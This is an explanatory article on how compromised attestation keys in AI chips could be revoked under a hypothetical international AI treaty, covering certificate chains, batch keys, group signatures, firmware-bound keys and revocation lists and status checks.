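# Revoking compromised AI chip attestation keys under an international treaty

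## What an attestation key proves and what revoking it does

Attestation is a technique in which a computer chip signs a report about its own identity, firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or activity, so that others can check the report remotely. Cloud companies already offer it to customers who want evidence that their data is on a genuine processor in a protected mode. AI governance researchers have proposed also using it under a treaty to limit the development of advanced AI, though no such treaty exists. Member states could have their AI chips, the specialised processors that run advanced AI systems, sign reports on where they are and what they compute, and the other parties could check those reports from abroad.

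Each chip signs with an attestation key, which the hardware is meant to keep secret for the life of the chip. If someone copies the key out of the hardware (key extraction), they can forge signatures that nobody can distinguish from the chip's own. The usual remedy is revocation, a permanent, published declaration that a key, or a certificate attached to it, should no longer be trusted. Revocation stops the forger, but it also prevents the chip's owner from proving anything with that key again. Under a treaty, the owner could be a state with hundreds of thousands of chips.

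Chips attract interest because computations are hard to observe from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that satellites and spies cannot give one state reliable, detailed knowledge of what another computes. Checking that a state follows AI rules therefore requires cooperation between a "Prover", who tries to show compliance, and a "Verifier", who examines the evidence. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than data or algorithms. In attestation, "verifier" has a slightly wider meaning and covers anyone who checks an attestation and decides whether to accept it, such as a cloud customer, an inspectorate or a rival government.

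### One attestation, step by step

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The signer of a certificate may need a certificate for its own key, and this forms a certificate chain that leads up to a root key the verifier already trusts.

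The H100, a data-centre AI chip from NVIDIA, is a documented example. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced its attestation by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's software on a server with eight of the chips. Their account is a reconstruction because much of the system is closed, and they filled some gaps from patents and driver code. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* confirms the part that matters most here, a chain of exactly five certificates.

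During manufacture NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into the chip's fuses, tiny elements that keep their setting permanently. When the chip starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (cryptographic fingerprints of the code) and so derives the attestation key. Different firmware yields a different key. The five certificates then connect that key to NVIDIA's root:

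| Certificate | Key it covers | Signer | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs reports | The chip's device identity key | The chip |
| Device identity | The key fused into this one chip | NVIDIA's provisioner key | The chip |
| Provisioner | The key that certifies individual chips | The model key | NVIDIA's driver software |
| Model | The key for a chip model | The root key | NVIDIA's driver software |
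| Root | NVIDIA's root key | Itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own stored copy |

The provisioner and model keys are intermediate keys between the root and the chips, and the certificates of many chips depend on each one.

To start an attestation, the verifier picks a random number, 32 bytes long in NVIDIA's system, and asks the chip for a report that contains it. This prevents anyone from replaying an old report, which would contain a different number. The chip assembles 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, adds its firmware and driver versions, and signs the report with the attestation key.

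The verifier follows the signatures up the chain to the root, using its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an online service whether the certificates in the chain are still in force; NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists the possible answers as good, revoked and unknown. (In the tool that Gu and colleagues traced, both checks come before the request for the report.) The verifier then uses the public key from the attestation certificate to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the random number matches. Last, it compares the fingerprints with reference values for approved firmware and drivers.

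The verifier's result is a list of separate findings. One finding in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* is whether the certificate chain is valid, expired, invalid or revoked. A revoked status comes with a reason, and with a warning if the revocation is only a suspension. NVIDIA supplies most of what the verifier relies on. Its *Architecture Overview* lists the reference values, the revocation service and an optional remote verifier among the company's cloud services. Unlike a cloud customer who has bought time on an NVIDIA chip, a government checking on a rival may not have decided to trust the company.

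### What a copied key is good for

A successful attestation proves only that something with access to the private key signed a report containing the fresh random number. It proves that the signer was a particular chip running particular firmware only if the key has never left that chip.

If a chip's attestation key has been copied to a laptop, the laptop can forge the chip's reports. It receives the verifier's random number, fills the 64 records with the approved reference values, which it can look up as the verifier does, signs the report and attaches the chip's genuine certificates. The report passes every check, even if the chip is running forbidden firmware, is in another country or has been taken apart in a laboratory. The attestation key alone supports only reports about the firmware version from which the chip derived it. A forger with the device identity key could sign attestation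 certificates for new keys and report whatever firmware the verifier requires.

Someone who extracts a chip's private key could forge anything a treaty might ask the chip to report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that attest to their location by answering queries from servers around the world, whose operators time the replies. It calls protection of the private key the main security issue, since the location "could be spoofed" with an extracted key. A machine in the declared data centre could answer the queries while the real chip works elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "workload certificates", in which chips sign statements that a certain AI model came from certain code and data. A forger with the key could sign such a statement for a training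 run that never took place.

The number of keys a cheat must extract depends on the aim of the attack, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on tamper-resistant devices that would enforce rules on AI chips. A few compromised chips would allow some violations, and a single one might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the controlled hardware. Breaking the rules on a larger scale requires more compromised chips.

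A treaty also changes who the attacker is. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's design is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is a fair reason to exclude them for a cloud service, but a poor one when the suspect owns the chips, has years to work on them and can sacrifice a few hundred.

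### Four ways for trust to fail

A hypothetical fleet of one million AI chips under a treaty illustrates the scale of the possible failures. State A holds 500,000 of the chips, State B 300,000 and State C 200,000.

**One chip's key.** Someone extracts the key of a single chip and the method does not carry over to others, perhaps because it took months of work on that one piece of silicon. If every chip has its own key, the treaty parties can revoke one certificate, and 999,999 chips go on attesting as before. (Some manufacturers have put the same key on many chips, a batch key, and a theft from one of those chips compromises the others.)

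**A flaw common to a chip model.** Even when each chip has its own key, a flaw shared across a model can let an attacker extract any of them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the protected mode of AMD's server processors, describes an example. AMD derives each processor's attestation key from secrets fused into that processor. Researchers recovered the seed of the key on AMD's Milan generation using software alone, by combining a flaw in the decryption of start-up firmware with missing protections on the fuses. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version on the affected processors. The flaw that gave them initial access has since been patched, but seeds copied before the patch remain compromised, and a verifier cannot tell from a signature which chips those seeds came from. Revoking only the keys known to be compromised would therefore leave others in use, but revoking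 the keys of the whole model would also invalidate those of every honest owner.

Whether the owners of a flawed chip model can recover depends on which secret leaked and where the chip stores it. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for small trusted computers outside data centres, distinguishes the cases. If the flaw is in the firmware and the fused secret is safe, new firmware gives the device a new key. If the fused secret has leaked, the device can get another only if its designers left spare fuses. A secret in battery-backed memory can be erased and rewritten, possibly remotely, but AI chips such as the H100 store theirs in fuses.

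**Intermediate and root keys** belong to the manufacturer and never sit on the chips. For its switch trays, a kind of networking equipment, NVIDIA documents a root key, an intermediate key for the product line, and further intermediate keys at each factory that certify individual devices. A thief with a factory's key could certify devices that do not exist. Revoking that key invalidates the fakes, but it also breaks the certificate chain of every genuine device the key certified, even though none of those devices has leaked a secret. A root key is harder still to revoke. It signs its own certificate, so no higher key can revoke it, and each verifier has to replace its stored copy. If all the chips in the example fleet depend on one root key, revoking it affects all one million.

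A second root key can partly protect against theft of the manufacturer's root key. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, lets a data-centre operator use its own root key to issue certificates for devices it has received. The operator relies on the manufacturer's certificate chain only once, when it issues them. If a thief later takes the manufacturer's root key, verifiers who trust the operator's root can keep accepting the devices already enrolled. Under a treaty, the operator might well be the state under inspection, so some other body would have to hold the second root key.

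The signature algorithm itself can also be broken, without anyone stealing a key. If a mathematical advance lets an attacker compute private keys from public ones, all keys of that type fail together, in all three states. The sample reply from the revocation service in NVIDIA's documentation is signed with ECDSA on a 384-bit elliptic curve. If status replies also use the broken algorithm, the attacker can forge a "good" status as easily as a report. Revocation then no longer works, and the parties need a different algorithm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) relays an industry consortium's warning that cryptography built into hardware cannot switch algorithms, so the hardware must be replaced when its algorithm is no longer secure.

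### A revoked chip still computes

Revoking a chip's key means changing an entry in a status service or adding one to a list that verifiers download. Verifiers then reject the chip's attestations, but the chip itself is unchanged and trains AI models as fast as before. If State A had cheated with extracted keys, revoking them would end the false reports but leave State A with all 500,000 chips in working order.

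Switching a chip off is a different operation from revoking its key and needs different hardware. Ansari lists it separately, as an enforcement mechanism in which a chip slows down or stops once its cryptographic licence lapses. A treaty could link the two by denying licences to chips with revoked certificates. Baker and colleagues sketch a similar design, in which chips throttle themselves unless the verifier regularly confirms their compliance. Without such a link, the owner of a chip with a revoked key loses credibility but keeps the chip's full computing power.

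A firmware update doesn't revoke a chip's old attestation key, even when it gives the chip a new one. The Open Compute Project's specification describes the effect on the old certificate as a reversible "deactivation". If the firmware returns to its earlier state, the old key and its certificate work again. An extracted copy of the old key works whatever firmware the chip is running, and verifiers will refuse it only if a revocation has been published.

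Under NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide, the owner of a chip whose certificate chain contains a revoked certificate should "stop the use of the current device or software and obtain a replacement". The guide is less strict about revoked certificates for drivers or firmware images, because the user can switch to another version. This advice suits a customer with one bad card whose main worry is confidentiality. A state might obtain replacements but keep using the old chips, since a chip that cannot attest is still useful for work that the state does not need to prove to anyone. Replacing chips on a national scale would also be expensive. At $30,000 for an H100, the price that Baker and colleagues use in a similar estimate, replacing State A's stock would cost $15 billion and replacing the whole fleet would cost $30 billion.

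### What the treaty proposals leave open

Designers of AI verification expect a lot from attestation but have written little about what to do when a key is compromised. Scher and Thiergart respond to the risk of key extraction with better protection against tampering. Ansari's survey covers 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, but not key revocation. The omission is odd because Ansari argues that, against nation-states, governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than to be absolutely tamper-proof. A regime that expects some break-ins and relies on detecting them needs a rule for what to do with the chip and its key afterward.

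The Open Compute Project's specification, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, describes how a device gets its identity certificates but leaves revocation out of scope. To revoke a certificate permanently, an owner needs a separate mechanism, such as a revocation list.

Baker and colleagues come closest to filling this gap. They write that secure key revocation "appears needed" and that, because it is a common function of cryptographic systems, stolen keys would not create permanent vulnerabilities. However, their immediate concern is a chip designer who might abuse the authority to sign firmware updates, and a designer's signing key can be replaced. Their table of possible responses to hardware flaws also lists key revocation "where applicable", alongside abandoning the vulnerable hardware or verifying by other means, but they do not work out when it would apply. Their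 reasoning only partly holds for attestation keys derived from fused secrets. Revoking such a key removes the verifier's vulnerability, but unless the chip can take on a new key, its owner is left with working hardware that can no longer attest to anything.

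## How keys are laid out across chips, and how many chips one stolen key takes down

The number of chips a revocation affects depends mostly on how the manufacturer assigned keys before selling the chips. It may have given each chip its own key, copied one key into thousands of chips, or tied the keys to firmware versions. Anyone who knows which key signs what can work out which chips revoking a stolen key would affect, and most of this section relies on this kind of design analysis. The analysis does not show how often thieves will succeed or whether a manufacturer built its chips as documented.

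### One key per chip

*T-Edge* describes one way to give every device its own key. The manufacturer assigns each device a public serial number. A provisioning service then runs a special start-up program on the device, which generates a private key, burns it into read-only memory and outputs only the matching public key. The service publishes a directory of serial numbers and public keys, and a device proves its identity by signing with the private key that matches its entry. If someone extracts a device's key, verifiers need to reject only that device's entry. The owner cannot replace the key with an update, because the device signs its reports with the key in read-only memory.

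Each report identifies the chip that signed it, so the owner has no privacy from verifiers. A state might object that a rival could track individual chips between sites. But a treaty that caps the number of chips needs some way to tell them apart, because otherwise 1,000 reports could all come from one chip.

Separate keys protect a fleet only as long as nobody stores them all in one place. Intel's SGX, a technology for running programs in sealed-off areas of a processor, gives each processor its own root provisioning key, but Intel keeps a copy from manufacture (Swami, 2017, *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*). A thief who stole those copies would have the key to every processor on file. In *T-Edge*, the private key never leaves the device, but the parties to a treaty would then have to trust the provisioning software. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar worry about tamper-proof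 enclosures for AI chips, since whoever builds the enclosure could include a backdoor for extracting the key.

### One key for a whole batch

Manufacturers usually use a batch key, shared by many devices, to protect users' privacy. Security keys, small devices that log people in to websites without a password, are one example. If each device signed with its own attestation key, websites could compare signatures and link a person's accounts. Under the "basic" attestation option in FIDO2, the industry standard for these devices, the manufacturer puts the same key in at least 100,000 devices, and a signature shows only that the signer belongs to the batch (Bindel, Gama and colleagues, *To attest or not to attest, this is the question*). Android phones have shared keys in a similar way.

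Once one device leaks the key, verifiers have to revoke the certificate of the whole batch. Bindel and colleagues conclude that owners would then have to replace the devices, because the key is hardcoded. Under a treaty, a batch key could also hide the culprit, because inspectors could trace forged reports only to a batch of 100,000 chips, and to a state only if the entire batch was in one country.

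Engineers disagreed about batch size when they discussed the web standard for these logins. Ackermann, in *Attestation privacy advice creates large scale security risks*, objected to wording that let a manufacturer use one key for everything it ships. If the manufacturer has sold ten million devices, one compromised device forces the revocation of all ten million. Ackermann (2019) proposed batches large enough to hide the individual user but otherwise small enough to limit the damage. Lindemann (2019) wanted an upper limit, perhaps in the millions, because a key in more devices is also a more attractive target. A larger batch therefore makes a theft more damaging and probably more likely.

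These figures suit consumer products better than AI chips, because a batch of 100,000 is 1% of ten million security keys but 10% of the example fleet.

An intermediary can provide privacy without shared keys. In another FIDO2 option, each device has its own long-term key and shows it only to a certificate authority. The authority certifies fresh attestation keys, which websites cannot link to one another. Bradley (2017) argued that such an authority would allow much smaller batches and could block compromised keys. According to Bindel and colleagues, users must rely on the authority to keep secret which device received which certificate, and to be online whenever a device needs one. Verifiers must also rely on it not to certify impostors, a condition rival states would find hard to accept.

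### What extractions cost the example fleet

Suppose a fleet has N chips in batches of B, and attackers extract keys from k chips that they pick at random. For any given chip, one extraction hits its batch with probability B/N and misses it with probability 1 − B/N. The chance that all k extractions miss is (1 − B/N)^k, so the expected share of the fleet that verifiers must revoke is

1 − (1 − B/N)^k

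For the example fleet of one million chips, this gives:

| Chips per key | 1 extraction | 3 extractions | 10 extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 chip | 3 chips | 10 chips |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |

Seven key extractions are enough to take down more than half the fleet on average if chips are in batches of 100,000, compared with 69 if they are in batches of 10,000. With the larger batches, the first extraction alone takes down 99,999 chips that nobody has tampered with.

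Random picking understates the damage an attacker could do when batches are large, because some extractions hit a batch that verifiers have already revoked. An attacker who wanted to disable the entire fleet would take one chip from each of the ten batches, which requires only ten extractions. Choosing the chips would be easy, since every chip in a batch presents the same certificate. A cheat who only wants to forge reports needs just one batch key to impersonate 100,000 chips, and extracting a second would only add to the risk of discovery.

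The formula takes the number of extractions, k, as given. A flaw shared by every chip of a model can push k towards the size of the fleet, and giving each chip its own key then no longer limits the damage.

### Group signatures

Group signatures are meant to give chips the privacy of a shared batch key while still allowing a single chip to be revoked. Every chip has its own private key, but one public key verifies signatures from the whole group, so a verifier learns only that some member signed. Two related schemes for hardware are direct anonymous attestation (DAA) and Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). EPID is in billions of chips (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026, *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*).

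To join the group, a chip chooses a secret number s and gets the issuer to certify it without revealing s. When the chip signs a report, it proves that it knows a certified secret and adds a tag that makes later revocation possible. To make the tag, the chip picks a fresh base h and computes h^s, in a number system where nobody can feasibly work out s from h and h^s. Two tags from the same chip have different bases, and an outsider cannot tell that they came from the same chip.

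If the stolen key itself is found, perhaps on a seized computer, the body in charge of revocation publishes it. Verifiers then raise the base in each incoming report to the power of every published key, and reject the report if any result equals its tag. This revokes one chip. The same test works on old reports, so publishing the key also removes the anonymity of the chip's past reports, as Swami points out.

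Often, though, a verifier has only a suspicious report and no key, so EPID also permits revocation by signature. The revoking body puts the report's base and tag on a list, and every chip must then prove, each time it signs, that its key did not produce any tag on the list.

The difficulty is to prove this without giving up anonymity. A chip could raise a listed base to its own secret and show that the result differs from the listed tag, but it would produce the same number every time and so become traceable. Jeudy and Sanders explain how the original design avoids this:

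1. The chip raises the listed base and the listed tag to a fresh random power r.
2. It raises the new base to its own secret s.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the chip computed all these numbers correctly and reveals nothing else.
4. The verifier compares the result of step 2 with the randomised tag. They match only if the chip's own key produced the listed tag, and in that case the verifier rejects the report.

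The revoking body can thus exclude a chip without learning which chip it is. Most of the burden falls on honest chips. Swami notes that each chip needs the latest list before it can sign, and that its signatures get longer as the list grows. The list can also grow much faster than the number of stolen keys. If a forger uses one stolen key to sign 1,000 reports before anyone notices, the revoking body cannot tell that the reports share a key and has to list every one.

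Lists of that length are a particular problem for versions of EPID designed to withstand quantum computers. Jeudy and Sanders cite a recent version in which a signature for a list of 1,000 entries is about 11.8 megabytes and takes the chip close to 90 seconds to generate. At that size, one report from each chip in the example fleet would add up to almost 12 terabytes. Their own design keeps the zero-knowledge proof the same size however long the list is, although each signature still includes a short element for every entry.

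The last resort is to revoke the whole group, which forces every honest member to obtain new credentials. Jeudy and Sanders consider this justified only in emergencies, such as the theft of the issuing authority's secret keys. Members can renew their group keys online if they have another way to prove that they are genuine. SGX processors prove this with a key derived from the root provisioning key. A thief who has extracted the root provisioning key could also rejoin under a new s after every revocation, so the issuer would have to bar the processor as well as its group key.

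Intel's service gave owners less privacy than the mathematics allows. Swami found that processors revealed a permanent identifier to Intel when they joined, and that they always put the customer's identifier into the base, which made signatures linkable. They also encrypted their signatures so that only Intel could check them, and everyone else had to trust Intel to report whether a signature was valid. Few governments would trust a company in a rival state to do that.

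But the base could be useful to a treaty. Swami mentions that a signer can reuse the same base to make its signatures linkable. This suggests that treaty parties could prescribe one base for each inspection. Every chip would then produce one tag per inspection, so verifiers could count the chips and notice when two machines shared a key. If the next inspection used a different base, they could not track a chip between inspections.

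For login devices, Lindemann favoured a DAA variant over batch keys as a better combination of privacy and security, but the second version of the web standard dropped that variant. *TokenWeaver* (Cremers, Horowitz and colleagues, 2024) instead uses two interwoven chains of tokens, one linkable and one unlinkable, so that an update can restore a compromised device to a secure state without letting services track its user. Bindel and colleagues propose replacing batch keys with a simplified version of this scheme. Such schemes suit an owner who is the victim of the theft, but a state that extracted the key from its own chip still has the chip and can attack it again after the update.

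### Keys tied to a firmware version

AMD's server processors, like the H100, get a new attestation key with new firmware. A one-way function combines the secrets in the fuses with the version numbers of the low-level software, including the microcode and the firmware of the security processor:

key = F(chip secret, firmware version)

AMD calls the result a VCEK. Because F works in only one direction, a thief who has a chip's key for version 7 cannot calculate its key for version 6 or 8. If the owner installs version 8, AMD's servers supply a certificate for the new key.

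*AMD SEV-SNP* describes two ways for verifiers to respond to a theft. AMD publishes a revocation list for each processor family and can add the certificate of one chip at one version to it. If a firmware flaw endangers every chip running version 7, verifiers can instead raise the minimum version they accept. Verifiers then reject all version 7 keys at once, even if nobody knows which chips the attackers reached. Honest owners can attest again once they have installed the update and the new certificate is available.

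After an update, AMD's servers take a while to provide the new certificates, and in the meantime a processor may run the new firmware but sign with the key for the old version. Reports therefore list both versions. Verifiers who raise their minimum version too early would reject owners who have already installed the fix. The processor also blocks rollback below a committed version, which makes it harder for an owner to deliberately return to flawed firmware.

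None of this helps once the chip secret itself has leaked, as on AMD's Milan generation. The thief can then derive keys even for versions AMD has not yet released, so verifiers have to reject the chip altogether.

The VCEK gives the owner no privacy because both the report and the certificate identify the chip. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative, the VLEK, which they load onto their machines. Its certificate does not name the chip. AMD holds the seeds for these keys, which are another secret kept outside the hardware. If a provider loaded the same VLEK onto many machines, it would be a batch key for that provider, and one leak would affect all of them.

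### Intermediate keys for products and factories

Even if every chip has its own key, the manufacturer decides how many certificates depend on one intermediate key. For its switch trays, NVIDIA gives each factory a separate key and keeps the product line's key at its headquarters. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard for login devices, recommends a separate issuing key for each model, so a problem with one model does not spread to others.

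Suppose four factories each certified 250,000 chips in the example fleet, each using its own key. If a thief steals one factory's key, verifiers have to revoke it, and a quarter of the fleet loses its certificate chain. If all four factories shared one key, the entire fleet would lose its chain. A factory's certificate also reveals a little about a chip's origin, even when the chip's own signature is anonymous.

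The theft of an intermediate key takes far more chips out of service than the extraction of a key from a single chip, but the damage is easier to repair. W3C points out that the keys inside the devices are still safe, so a manufacturer that recorded their public keys can issue new certificates under a new intermediate key. In the example, 250,000 chips could return to service without anyone touching the hardware. The record would need to predate the theft, since a thief could have added nonexistent devices to a later one.

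When a device's own key leaks, the manufacturer may have to ship a firmware update and inject new keys. W3C warns that if the manufacturer cannot do this, verifiers may be unable to trust any further attestations from the device. The damage to one chip can therefore last longer than the damage from breaking 250,000 certificate chains.

### Batches and national borders

A treaty that uses batch keys faces a dilemma over how to distribute the batches among states. This argument is an inference from the designs and arithmetic above, with an analogy from car communication. It does not come from a published treaty proposal.

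Suppose the example fleet has ten batches of 100,000 chips, and the manufacturer ships the chips in each batch without regard to destination. Each batch then has about 50,000 chips in State A, 30,000 in State B and 20,000 in State C. If someone in State A extracts a key and it is revoked, every state loses a tenth of its stock, and half of the revoked chips are in countries that had no part in the theft. States B and C would have reason to oppose the revocation, even if it were necessary. A state could even harm its rivals by leaking a key from one of its own chips.

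The manufacturer could instead confine each batch to one country, with five batches for State A, three for State B and two for State C. An extraction would then affect only the state where it happened, but not equally:

| State where the extraction happens | Loss with mixed batches | Loss with national batches |
|---|---|---|
| A (500,000 chips) | 10% of every state's stock | 20% of A's stock |
| B (300,000 chips) | 10% of every state's stock | 33% of B's stock |
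| C (200,000 chips) | 10% of every state's stock | 50% of C's stock |

National batches are hardest on the state with the fewest chips. They also make any state easy to single out. Two entries on a revocation list would shut out all of State C's chips and no others. Every attestation would also reveal which country the manufacturer intended the chip for.

Designers of car communication systems have faced the privacy half of this problem. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (Papadimitratos, Buttyan and colleagues, 2009) describes a system in which each region's authority gives cars temporary certificates under changing pseudonyms. Because the certificates name the authority, an observer in the eastern Balkans could guess that all messages with Swiss certificates come from the same car. To prevent this, a visiting car proves its registration to the local authority and then uses local certificates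 while it is there. A similar rule could move an imported AI chip to the importing state's batch, but only if the chip can take on a new key.

Smaller batches make the dilemma less severe. With batches of 10,000 chips, State C would have twenty batches and would lose 5% of its stock to one extraction. Giving each chip its own key solves the problem for the chips' keys, but not for the intermediate keys. A factory's key may cover exports to many countries, so a theft from the factory would affect all of them. If a manufacturer makes a model for a single country and follows the advice to give each model its own issuing key, revoking that key would affect only that country.

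### Why a burned-in key is hard to replace

*BOLT* (2025), a paper on secure hardware accelerators, gives fuses and boot ROM as typical places to store an accelerator's private attestation key. A key in either place cannot be replaced. Each fuse can change only once, so burning more of them can spoil an old key but cannot write a freshly chosen one in its place. Boot ROM is part of the chip's circuitry, and a secret written into the circuit design would also be identical in every chip made from it, making it a batch key.

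The same limit applies to keys that the chip uses to check others. In *T-Edge*, the device permanently stores a fingerprint of the public key it uses to check its start-up software. If the matching private key leaks, a thief can sign malicious start-up software that the device will accept, and the manufacturer cannot make the device switch to a different key.

Spare fuses let a chip replace a leaked secret a fixed number of times. A chip with room for four secrets could survive three compromises. But if the factory burns in all four at the start, an attack that reads the first may well read the rest. Slots left blank until needed contain nothing to steal, but then the new secret has to get into the right chip after the old one has leaked.

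Replacing a stolen key remotely is difficult because the manufacturer normally identifies a distant chip by its secret. A thief with a copy of that secret could pose as the chip and receive the replacement key on a laptop. Having the chip generate the new key does not solve this, because the manufacturer must still confirm that the public key it receives came from that chip. Remote replacement is therefore safe only if the chip has another secret that the thief did not obtain. Otherwise, someone trustworthy has to handle the chip in person.

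Rewritable storage removes the limit on the number of replacements. In the car system of Papadimitratos and colleagues, the authority can load new long-term keys into the security module by sending signed commands, which the module checks using two stored root public keys, K1 and K2. If a thief steals K1's private key, the authority uses that key to sign a command revoking K1, then loads a new key with a command signed under K2. Once K1 is revoked, the module refuses commands to revoke K2, so a single theft cannot remove both. The arrangement fails only if both root keys are compromised. It protects a device against the loss of the authority's key, but does not help the authority distinguish the real device from someone with a copy of the device's key.

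The same module has a battery and a tamper detector, and erases its private keys if someone tries to open it. Erasable storage can therefore prevent some key extractions and help operators recover from others. In a large fleet, however, false alarms would also erase the keys of chips that nobody had tampered with.

Some designs avoid storing the key. *Part II* of a study of tamper-resistant devices for AI chips (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny physical differences between pieces of hardware. The source could be a conductive mesh in the wall of the enclosure around a chip. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, so the key is lost before the intruder can use it to sign anything. This needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active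 sensors. If an attacker copies the key and leaves the mesh intact, the mesh will keep producing the same compromised key. The owner would have to replace the enclosure or use a design that combines the mesh's secret with something changeable that the attacker can't reach.

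## How a revocation reaches verifiers, and what it does to past reports

A revocation has no effect until verifiers learn of it. They can download a list of revoked certificates, ask an online service about a particular certificate, rely on short-lived certificates, or accept only chips on an approved list. These methods differ in how long a revoked chip can keep passing verification, whether they work offline, and what they reveal about the verifier. Technical standards and vendors' manuals describe how such systems should behave, but not how quickly operators act in practice.

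### Revocation lists

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a file that an issuer signs and republishes regularly, perhaps hourly, daily or weekly. Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets out the standard internet format, known as RFC 5280. The list gives the issuer's name, the date of issue, the latest date for the next list, and a number that rises with each new list. Each entry contains:

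- the certificate's serial number, up to 20 bytes long
- the revocation date, when the issuer processed the revocation
- an optional reason code, such as key compromise
- an optional invalidity date, when the issuer knows or suspects that the key was compromised, which may be earlier than the revocation date

Because the issuer signs the list, verifiers can safely fetch it from a server they do not trust.

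Even a list naming all one million chips in the example fleet would be fairly small, at about 68 megabytes. The serial number in NVIDIA's sample status query is 8 bytes long, and an entry with a serial number of that length takes about 28 bytes in the standard's binary encoding, or 68 with a reason code and an invalidity date. With the longest serial numbers, the full list would be about 79 megabytes. The standard also allows "delta" lists, which contain only changes since an earlier list. If 1,000 chips were revoked in a day, the delta list would be about 68 kilobytes. Software can comply with the standard without supporting delta lists, so a treaty would have to require that support.

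A new entry normally appears in the next scheduled list. If the issuer publishes daily and revokes a chip just after one list comes out, verifiers may accept the chip for almost 24 more hours. The issuer can publish an extra list early, but verifiers who wait for their current copy to expire will not see it.

### Status checks

To run a status check (OCSP), NVIDIA's verifier queries an online service about the certificates in a chip's chain. It sends a certificate's serial number and two fingerprints that identify the issuer, and the service returns a signed answer.

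Under *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), an answer of "good" need only mean that no current certificate with that serial number is revoked. It does not confirm that the certificate was ever issued, so a thief with a factory's signing key could invent a device with an unused serial number and still get a "good" answer. The standard lets services answer "revoked" for certificates that were never issued, and a treaty could require this.

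Verifiers can store answers for later use, which creates a delay like that of a list. NVIDIA's sample answer is valid for 24 hours from 05:56:09 on 11 September 2024. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate during that period, a verifier using the stored answer could keep accepting the certificate for up to 24 hours, or 12 hours on average if the revocation came at a random moment. The sample concerns a certificate for firmware or driver reference values, so these figures assume that answers about chips last equally long. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, NVIDIA's own software discards a stored answer when it expires, or sooner if the user sets a shorter limit.

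Santesson and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this delay by replaying an old "good" answer after the revocation. An attacker who controls the verifier's connection could request an answer every minute and keep the last one from before the revocation, which would let the revoked chip pass for almost a full day. Verifiers can prevent this by including a fresh random number in each query and requiring it in the signed answer. A revoked chip can then pass only until the service updates its records. Under NVIDIA's *Usage* instructions, its verifier includes and checks the number by default, although the sample query left it out.

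The service has to sign a new answer for each of these queries. If each state checked all the chips of the other two every day, the example fleet would generate two million queries a day, or about 23 a second, which is a modest load. IETF's *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* is meant for systems with millions or hundreds of millions of certificates.

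Random numbers do not protect verifiers if someone steals the key that signs the answers to their revocation queries. In NVIDIA's sample, the certificate for that key was valid for three years and carried a marker exempting it from revocation checks. Santesson and colleagues caution that, while such a certificate is valid, a compromise of its key is as serious as a compromise of the key that signs revocation lists. They mention issuing certificates with very short lifetimes as an option. With the sample's certificate, a thief who could also intercept queries could have passed off revoked certificates as good for up to three years.

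### Certificates that expire and lists of approved chips

An issuer can do without revocation by giving chips certificates that last only a few days and refusing to renew those of compromised chips. With weekly renewals, the example fleet would need about 143,000 new certificates a day, or fewer than two a second. A compromised chip could pass verification for at most seven days after its last renewal. Verifiers would need only the root key and a clock they trust, not a revocation list. However, the chips' owners would depend on the issuer, and if it stopped working for more than a week, none of the one million chips could be attested.

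NVIDIA does not appear to use short-lived certificates for its chips. In a sample attestation result that Intel (2026) published for its verification service, the certificate chains of two NVIDIA chips expire on 31 December 9999. The RFC 5280 standard lets an issuer drop a revoked certificate from its revocation list only after the certificate has expired, so a revoked certificate with that expiry date would stay on the list permanently.

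An allowlist names the chips that verifiers accept and excludes all others. The directory of public keys in the *T-Edge* design could serve as one. With a 32-byte fingerprint for each key, an allowlist for the example fleet would take up 32 megabytes. Unlike a revocation list, it would exclude fake devices that a thief had certified with a stolen factory key. A treaty that limits the number of chips would probably need a register of them anyway. But verifiers with an outdated copy of the allowlist would accept chips that have since been removed and reject chips that have since been added. If the register also recorded each chip's country, anyone with a copy could count each state's declared stock.

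### Offline verifiers and what the operator learns

The table compares the methods, assuming that lists come out daily and verifiers reject expired data.

| Method | Longest a revoked chip can pass | Verifier offline | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | About 24 hours | Can use its last copy until it expires | Who downloads the list, but not which chips they check |
| Status check, stored answer | About 24 hours | Can check only chips with an unexpired answer | Who first asked about each chip, and when |
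| Status check, fresh random number | Until the service updates its records | Cannot check | Who asks about each chip, and when |
| Certificate renewed weekly | Seven days | Can check as usual | Which chips renew, but not who checks them |
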